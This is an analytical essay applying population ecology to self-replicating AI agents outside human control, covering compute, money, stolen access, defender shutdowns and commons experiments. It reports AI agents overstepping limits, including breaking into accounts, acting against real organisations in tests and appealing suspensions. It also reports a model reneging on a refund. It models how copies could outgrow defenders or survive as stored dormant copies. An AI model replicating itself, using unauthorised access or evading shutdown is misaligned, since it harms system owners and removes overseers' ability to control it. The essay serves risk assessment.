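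One reason is that an agent has to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four independent steps succeeded 60% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed in only 13% of attempts. The agent could try again, but each failure might alert someone.

More recent models have completed the whole sequence in tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models anyone can download did so against simple targets, and that the leading models succeeded at substantially higher rates. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed point in opposite directions.

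That review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so its rating is a poor guide to what newer models can do, but its objection to artificial tests still applies. Copying onto a simple target doesn't show that an agent could survive for months while people tried to remove it. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions.

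### Compute

Compute is mostly a flow. A chip that runs an agent today can run it again tomorrow, but an hour that nobody uses is lost. If a data centre has 1,000 idle chip-hours a day and each copy of an agent needs one chip around the clock, the idle hours can run 41 copies each day. The copies can't use hours that went idle last year, so compute doesn't give them an accumulated surplus like the untouched lichen that let the reindeer population boom.

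In this respect compute resembles seaweed washing up on a beach, except that someone owns the chips and can take them back. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a replication test in which an automated process periodically reclaims resources by shrinking the services running on the machines. Extra demand can also push up the price of compute. The more of a machine's capacity an agent uses, the more likely the machine's owner is to notice.

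The number of idle chips also varies over the day. There might be 1,000 at night but only 100 at midday. The Richtersveld goats needed food all year, so the dry season's food supply limited their population. An agent can instead save its state to a file at noon and resume at midnight, so a shortage of compute would be more likely to pause copies than to destroy them. The number of running copies could fall by 90% in a day and recover the next.

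To use idle chips, agents would have to rent them or get onto them without permission. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour per H100, renting 10,000 of them would cost about $175 million a year. How much compute the agents could use would therefore depend on their money and access.

### Money

Money is a stock plus an income, and an agent can live on the stock for a long time while its business loses money. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has let several of them run real businesses. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a talk by the company's co-founder, gives the accounts of a shop in San Francisco that versions of the model Claude ran from 4 March to 22 June 2026:

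| Shop accounts over 110 days | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from 512 sales | $17,194 |
| Cost of running the model | $15,744 |
| Bank balance at the start | about $100,000 |
| Bank balance at the end | $66,612 |

The average sale brought in $34, and running the model cost $31 per sale, not counting goods, staff or rent. If all the revenue went into the bank account, about $50,600 must have left it, or nearly three dollars for every dollar earned. At that rate, the remaining money would last another seven months.

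The business was running mainly on the money it had started with, just as the growing reindeer herd lived on its lichen. A customer could easily have thought the business was doing well, because it was open, selling things and hiring staff.

A shop is a harsh test because an agent selling digital work wouldn't need to rent a building, and Petersson says rent caused the larger drop in the balance. But that agent would still have to pay for a model, and the shop's model alone cost 92% of revenue.

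The company's café in Stockholm also lost money. Under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000. Results improved somewhat after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over, but the publicity from the opening had faded by then, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better. A radio station run by Claude spent its income almost as soon as it arrived, partly on new songs. An agent like that would get into trouble soon after its income fell, much as an income breeder has fewer young soon after food runs short.

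Simulated businesses have done better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' main test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports scores of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182 in a version with competing machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a skilled person could make about $63,000.

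Petersson's trend line for the best Western models rises by about $800 a month, but it includes only models that made a profit. Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, and Petersson links this to its developer, Anthropic, dropping some training in business skills.

*AutoVend* (2026) sets agents the harder task of managing a network of machines that share a warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple stock-control rule.

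The simulated profits may also overstate what an agent could keep earning. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then avoided paying it, reasoning that every dollar counted. A business can profit this way for a while, but it uses up its customers' trust, which an agent has little reason to preserve in a test that ends after a year. Another model, Claude Fable 5, considered withholding a payment because the customers were only simulated, so it might have treated real customers differently.

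There is less evidence for purely digital work. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, but agents have improved since then. They also mention a social media report that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Another system they describe costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous operation. An agent with that income and those costs would just about break even. However, the two figures come from different systems, and one week's earnings don't show that the income would last.

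Even if one agent can support itself this way, a thousand might not be able to. The blog posts earned about ten cents each. A thousand agents working at the same pace would publish two million posts a week, but the number of readers would stay roughly the same, so each post would probably earn less. The agents would have to share this flow of income, so density dependence would limit their numbers.

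Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and that tests rarely measure revenue and running costs together. They argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a few kinds of work, or only some of the time. That is reasonable if the agent can save enough in profitable periods or stop running in unprofitable ones.

### Access

*Access* is anything that lets an agent use a system or service that belongs to someone else, such as an account, a password, an unpatched software flaw or a person's trust. Each can provide a steady flow of use while it lasts. Agents can deplete the supply, because using a means of access can expose it, and the owner may then cut it off.

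In a July 2026 test, AI agents shared a limited resource on a small scale. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure their hacking skills, and some agents acted against real people and organisations without being told to. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that several agents shared one account on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code. The account allowed 5,000 requests an hour, and one agent left instructions telling the others to conserve them.

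The hourly allowance was a flow that renewed however much the agents had used, but it depended on accounts they could lose. GitHub suspended the accounts involved, which ended the flow, and an agent then appealed to get them back. The agents had managed the hourly limit carefully, but saving requests could not protect them from suspension once GitHub noticed what they were doing.

OpenAI disclosed a separate case on 21 July, a few days before AISI's test began. Agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and compromised accounts on other online services (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). Account owners can usually end such access by changing their passwords, but only after they notice it.

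Some fixes also remove access for every later agent. Faults in test environments run by Irregular, a security company, let models from Anthropic and OpenAI reach the public internet. After the OpenAI case, Irregular told OpenAI the faults were no longer active and that it had added safeguards. AISI paused its riskiest tests after its own incident. By 1 October it had restricted agents' internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, and it was resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

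Many website owners have reacted similarly to AI crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI companies, by telling them to stay away or blocking them outright. A rule against all crawlers also shuts out those that never caused trouble. Reindeer on St. Matthew had a comparable effect on one another when they trampled lichen that others could have eaten.

These cases may make access look more fragile than it is, because people can report and close only the access that they discover. Access is also partly renewable, because companies release software with new flaws and people keep giving agents more to do. AISI examined over 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. How large a population access could support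 for long depends on whether new access appears faster than defenders close it, and the incidents don't show whether it does.

### Depletion or predation

When a defender closes an account or repairs a flaw, the agents have less to live on, which resembles depletion. When a defender shuts down a running copy, the population loses a member and its resources stay as they were, which is closer to predation. Defenders did both in 2026:

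| Response | What the agents lost | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular fixed its test environments | Openings that later agents could also have used | Depletion |
| GitHub suspended accounts | Access that several agents shared | Depletion |
| AISI stopped its test | The running agents | Predation |
| AISI restricted internet access for later tests | Openings that nobody had yet used | Plants that produce defences after animals browse them |

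The plants that hares browse may be the best general parallel because, unlike the lichen that reindeer eat, they respond to being eaten. Defenders likewise respond to the use of a resource by making it harder to use, and they may also protect similar resources that no agent has touched. Agents could then lose access much faster than their own consumption would suggest.

AISI could stop its agents within an hour of receiving an alert because it was running the test. GitHub could suspend their accounts, but the agents kept running. Defenders would often be in GitHub's position when facing agents outside anyone's control. The companies that rent out computers or sell the use of AI models could still shut down many of these agents, unless the agents had their own copy of the weights and machines that no defender could reach.

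Whether defenders mostly close access or mostly shut down copies matters for any forecast, because the two have opposite effects on small populations. A small population uses little access, so depletion hardly slows it until it has grown. Shutdowns can eliminate it early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy starts a new one every 20 days on average, and that defenders can find and shut down 20 copies a day. The number of copies, N, then changes by

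$$\frac{dN}{dt} = 0.05N-20$$

Growth and removal by defenders balance at 400 copies. A population of 300 would be gone in 28 days, while one of 500 would reach 1,000 in 36 days and keep growing faster. Above 400, the defenders cannot stop the growth, which continues until the population runs short of money or access.

A population of agents that crashed because it had used up its access would leave little for the next one. If it crashed because defenders shut down copies without closing the openings they had used, new agents could multiply as soon as the defenders relaxed. Something similar happened on Isle Royale, where moose numbers rose sharply once wolves no longer controlled them.

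Defenders also don't need the agents to survive, so they can keep hunting when few agents are left. Guam's snakes could keep hunting the island's birds as the birds became rare because they also had lizards to eat. But a company may move its security staff to other work once incidents become rare, and a stored copy of an agent could still exist after they stop looking.

Speed would matter as much as the number of defenders. At the growth rate in the example, one copy would take about 120 days to become 400 if nobody intervened. If the population doubled every day, the same defenders would have to act before it reached 29 copies, which it would do in less than five days.

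## Whether AI agents would overshoot

The equations for reindeer eating lichen also describe AI agents using up access, if used access doesn't come back. Nobody has measured how many openings exist or how quickly agents would use them up, so the figures in the example below are invented.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose ten agents start copying themselves and their number doubles every week, so r is 0.099 per day. They can find 100,000 usable points of access, such as accounts, passwords and unpatched flaws. Each agent uses up one point every ten days, so a is 0.1 per day. If ab = r, as in the fit for the St. Paul reindeer, then b is 0.99 agents per point, and the population stops growing when about one unused point is left per agent, which is ten days' supply.

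The finite-stock formulas give the time and size of the peak:

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{0.099}\ln\frac{0.099\times 100{,}000}{0.1\times 10} \approx 93 \text{ days}, \qquad N_{\text{peak}} \approx \frac{0.099\times 100{,}000}{0.1\,e} \approx 36{,}000$$

The exact solution fills in the rest:

| Day | Agents | Points of access left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 35 | 320 | 99,700 |
| 70 | 9,200 | 90,200 |
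| 84 | 27,100 | 66,100 |
| 93 | 36,400 | 36,500 |
| 105 | 12,000 | 3,700 |
| 112 | 880 | 130 |

On day 70 the agents still have 90% of the access, but their population peaks only 23 days later. It then falls by nearly 98% in 19 days.

Ten times as much access would raise the peak to about 364,000 agents and delay it by only 23 days. Someone who misjudged the amount of access tenfold could therefore predict the date of the peak to within about three weeks, but not its size.

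The assumption that ab = r affects how abruptly growth ends. If agents never slowed down, there would be about 99,000 of them when they used the last point, also around day 93, and they would all run out at once. Real agents would probably take the easiest openings first, so their growth would slow earlier than in the table.

New access would keep some agents going but wouldn't prevent the crash. If 100 new points appeared every day, enough for 1,000 agents, the population would still fall by more than 95%. It would dip to about 600 and then settle at 1,000.

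### Delays of a few days

Rented compute doesn't wear out with use the way access does, so the delayed logistic, which keeps K fixed, suits compute better. At r = 0.099 a day, which means doubling every week, a lag of less than about 4 days produces no overshoot, and a lag of more than about 16 days produces cycles that never die out. If the agents doubled every month instead, the two thresholds would be about 16 and 68 days. For the reindeer, the lower threshold was 1.3 years.

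An agent could check its bank balance before making each copy, so some of its responses would take only seconds. Longer lags would come from its dealings with people. An agent that has paid for a month of server time can keep running for weeks after its income stops. If a company takes three weeks to notice a stolen password, the population will have grown eightfold by then.

But the price of compute could rise soon after demand does. A strong enough immediate response would let the population settle at a steady size despite the longer lags, as in Ruan's version of the delayed logistic model.

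### Language models sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of whether language models hold back when they share a limited resource. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. A second version uses a pasture, and a third uses a river that factories pollute.

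The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4 Turbo. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept it going that long, and four of those eight used up the whole resource in the first month of every run. All these models are long out of date, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

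Talking to each other helped the agents avoid overuse. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four best models, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable catch. These agreements were fragile, though. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%.

Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions. Groups survived four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a note with the sustainable limit and what would happen if everyone exceeded it. But the note also meant that agents didn't have to calculate the limit themselves, so the improvement doesn't show that they lacked only foresight. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Willis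 and colleagues, in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a shared resource better than short-sighted ones.

Newer models still fail when the resource is scarce. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery with eight models. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round, or 35 in total, and starves if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. In half the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each percentage in the table is the share of 40 runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

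| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the abundant lake is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. All the groups could talk, so communication alone was not enough to save them in the harder games.

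The smallest lake could have fed four of the five agents at seven units each, but on average fewer than one remained at the end, with or without laws. The agents often proposed removing a member, but they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the member to be removed, and keeping the fifth agent usually led to the loss of nearly all of them.

The success rate in the smallest lake rose from 2.5% to 27.5% when the models could reason at greater length before acting and the community started with a treasury of 100 units. Five agents need at most seven units a round more than the lake supplies, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for 14 rounds, and the game lasts only 12. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents had learned to live on what the lake supplies.

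In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve and no way to communicate. They instructed each copy to maintain its own electricity service and warned in the prompt that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The reserve regrew fastest when half full, like the self-renewing food in the grazing models. Unless they cut back, the agents together needed 11 kWh from the reserve each round. The researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrew.

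All three models tested kept the reserve healthy when it could replace up to 13.75 kWh a round. At 11 kWh, two still did and the third came very close. At 9.17 kWh, all three drained it. Over the first 12 rounds, the models requested an average of 21% more than the most the reserve could replace, and by rounds 5 to 7 it had dropped below its most productive level.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would still preserve the reserve if each round mattered to them 5% less than the one before. With a 10% discount, they would drain it, much as the language models did. The models therefore acted as if later rounds mattered little to them, although this doesn't show how they reasoned.

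### Why these games are weak evidence

Games like these provide little evidence about whether a population of agents would overshoot, mainly because they fix the number of players. A herd overshoots by breeding, but the agents in the fishery could not copy themselves. The games test whether agents limit what they take, but barely test whether they would limit their own numbers. Rehm's votes on removing members come closest to testing that.

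The setting is also artificial. The agents see how much of the resource is left and can't look for another lake. Agents on the internet wouldn't know how many unrepaired flaws remained, so they would find it harder to judge when to stop. But they could look for other resources, so they might not need to stop so soon.

The wording of the instructions can change the results a lot. In one of Rehm's tests, agents approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time, depending on a single added sentence. An agent told to spread might behave quite differently from one told to keep itself running. Language models' training data probably also includes a great deal about overfishing and shared pastures, and the models may recognise the problem more readily in a test than in a real shortage.

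Neither 2026 study used the year's strongest models, which might plan better. Longer reasoning improved results in Rehm's smallest lake, which suggests the strongest models would too, but most runs with longer reasoning there still failed.

### A worm that filled the network

Slammer, a computer worm released in January 2003, is a case of self-copying software reaching a limit. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and sent copies of itself to random internet addresses.

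According to NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), an announcement to network operators, the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infection would grow to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm infected at least that many machines, and after about three minutes it was probing more than 55 million addresses a second.

Slammer's growth then slowed. CAIDA (2003), an internet research group in San Diego, compared the number of probes with a standard model of a worm that scans at random. The two matched closely until probes per second abruptly levelled out. The worm's own traffic had filled the available bandwidth, and some networks had shut down under the load. David Moore of CAIDA told CU Times that the worm had "interfered with its own growth".

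An earlier worm, Code Red, spread much more slowly than Slammer because it had to wait for replies. CAIDA explains that Slammer didn't wait, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Bandwidth was therefore the main limit on Slammer's growth.

The Slammer worm's growth levelled off without a collapse because using bandwidth doesn't deplete it, and an infected machine keeps running when the network is full. The networks that shut down are a partial exception, since the worm's own traffic removed some of the capacity it depended on.

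A population of AI agents limited mainly by compute would probably level off in much the same way. Slammer is a poor guide to what happens when agents run out of money or access, because the worm needed no money and infected every machine through the same flaw.

### What agents could do that reindeer can't

Agents could plan ahead. In the invented example, the population reaches 1,000 on about day 47, when it has used only 1% of the access. If the agents stopped copying themselves then, the remaining access would last another 990 days. If they kept copying themselves, it would be almost gone in about ten weeks. They could predict the shortage without knowing the exact size of the stock, because even a tenfold error moves the peak by only 23 days.

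Agents could also go dormant, because a saved copy needs only storage space, whereas a reindeer that stops eating dies. Whether a population of agents had crashed would therefore depend on whether the count included stored copies.

When one resource ran short, agents could switch to another more easily than reindeer can switch from lichen to grass. An agent that lost a stolen account might rent a server, or move to a smaller model that costs less to run. Unlike reindeer, agents could also increase their supply of resources by earning money.

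The total supply of compute is growing too. Dean (2025) predicted in *Compute Forecast* that the compute available for AI worldwide would multiply. Agents that increased more slowly than the supply might never reach a limit, but the growth in supply would delay fast-growing agents only slightly. If the base in the invented example doubled every year, agents doubling every week would reach the limit less than two days later than if the base stayed fixed. After that, their numbers could rise only as fast as the base.

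### Why foresight may not be enough

Foresight prevents overshoot only if nearly all the agents act on it. If 999 of the 1,000 agents stopped copying themselves but one agent and its descendants continued, the remaining access would run out in about 115 days instead of 990. The other agents could foresee this too, and might decide to take what they could before then.

A larger share of uncooperative agents can ruin a resource even without multiplying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a game in which cooperators take half of their share of the stock each round and the others take all of theirs. What remains can at most triple before the next round. If a fraction c of the players cooperate, a small stock changes by a factor of

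$$\frac{c}{2}\times 3 = 1.5c$$

each round, so it can recover only if more than two thirds of the players cooperate. A simple majority is not enough.

Group size also affects whether agents would overshoot. In the energy experiment, each of the four agents could expect to bear about a quarter of the harm from its own overuse. In a population of 36,000, an agent would bear almost none of that harm, so even a patient, self-interested agent would have little reason to hold back.

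The experiments give little support for the idea that copies of one model would coordinate more easily than strangers. The groups that drained the energy reserve, and most of those that emptied the lake, were made up of copies of one model. Each copy could expect the others to reason as it does, which might make coordination easier, but the copies might also become less alike as people gave them different instructions.

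Nobody knows whether restrained or unrestrained agents would spread faster. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* models competition between cooperative and uncooperative AI systems. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that uncooperative ones will probably spread better, but EleutherAI treats this as an open question, and its central estimate gives neither side an advantage. The model is about how governable AI systems are, so it has little direct bearing on copies sharing a resource. But where lost access doesn't come back, restrained agents leave more of it for unrestrained ones.

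Dormancy also has a drawback. Stored copies don't starve, so they can all return when the resource does. At the rate in the example, 30,000 stored copies would use up 1,000 new points of access in eight hours. To avoid this, the copies would have to agree on which of them should stay dormant, and Rehm's agents were bad at such decisions.

Switching resources can also delay a shortage but make it worse, because the population keeps growing in the meantime. The St. Matthew herd kept growing after its lichen ran low. Earnings are a more lasting solution, but only if they continue to cover costs as more agents compete for the same customers.

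Overshoot therefore seems plausible for agents that copy themselves quickly and rely on stolen access or start-up money, but much less likely for agents that rent compute with money they earn. A sharp fall in the number of running copies is more likely than the loss of every copy, because storing a copy is cheap.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, imagines very fast AI progress led by a fictional company called OpenBrain. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, the blogger Alvin Ånestrand (2025) adds AI agents that copy themselves outside human control. In his version, they begin to spread in mid-2026, after a company releases a capable model that anyone can download. He gives these numbers:

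| Date in the scenario | Agents |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | The first appear |
| November 2026 | About 100,000 |
| Early 2027 | About 1 million |
| Mid-2027 | 1.7 million |

If the first 100,000 agents all came from one agent released in early July, their number would have to double about every week, as in the invented example. But in the scenario people deploy many of the agents, so the agents could be copying themselves more slowly. The population later grows tenfold in roughly five months, then by only 70% over the next few months.

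The slowdown fits the idea of "saturation", a level at which various bottlenecks make further growth difficult. The "Rogue AI Count Forecast", one of the supporting analyses, estimates that level. In the scenario, governments limit growth by shutting down the most harmful agents and monitoring compute, and cloud companies have to check their customers' identities. Ånestrand adds in an online comment that model size is also a limit. Agents based on Agent-2, the scenario's leading model of early 2027, would need so much computing power that there could be at most a few million of them.

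These limits make the population level off without overshooting, as Slammer did. This is reasonable if compute is the main limit. But the scenario also assumes that agents can keep finding new access, because later agents can get past most of the obstacles people put in their way. It leaves out the possibility that they use up openings faster than new ones appear.

The agents could also run out of money. In the scenario, 70% of them work to earn an income, and people typically give agents some cryptocurrency to start with. If their businesses lost money, as Andon Labs' real shop did, the number of agents could rise for months on their start-up money and fall once it was gone. The scenario avoids this by assuming that the agents earn enough to pay for more compute.

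The one big replacement in the scenario has a different cause. Copies of the stolen Agent-2 replace most of the earlier agents in early 2027, much as quagga mussels displaced zebra mussels. A count of only the older agents would show a crash, even though the total population was growing.

No self-sustaining population of AI agents was known by early October 2026, so events have lagged behind the scenario. The Rogue AI Agent Tracker (2026), a machine-written website and therefore a weak source, had recorded no lasting spread outside tests by mid-June. A population that started with one agent in early October would have to double about every three days to reach 100,000 by the end of November.

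A delay of a few months wouldn't refute the scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90% of the speed that *AI 2027* had predicted. Stretching the scenario's dates to match, counting from April 2025, would move the first agents to between late August 2026 and January 2027, and the count of 100,000 to between January and July 2027. This adjustment is rough because it accounts only for AI progress, while the spread of agents also depends on who releases a capable model and how quickly defenders respond.
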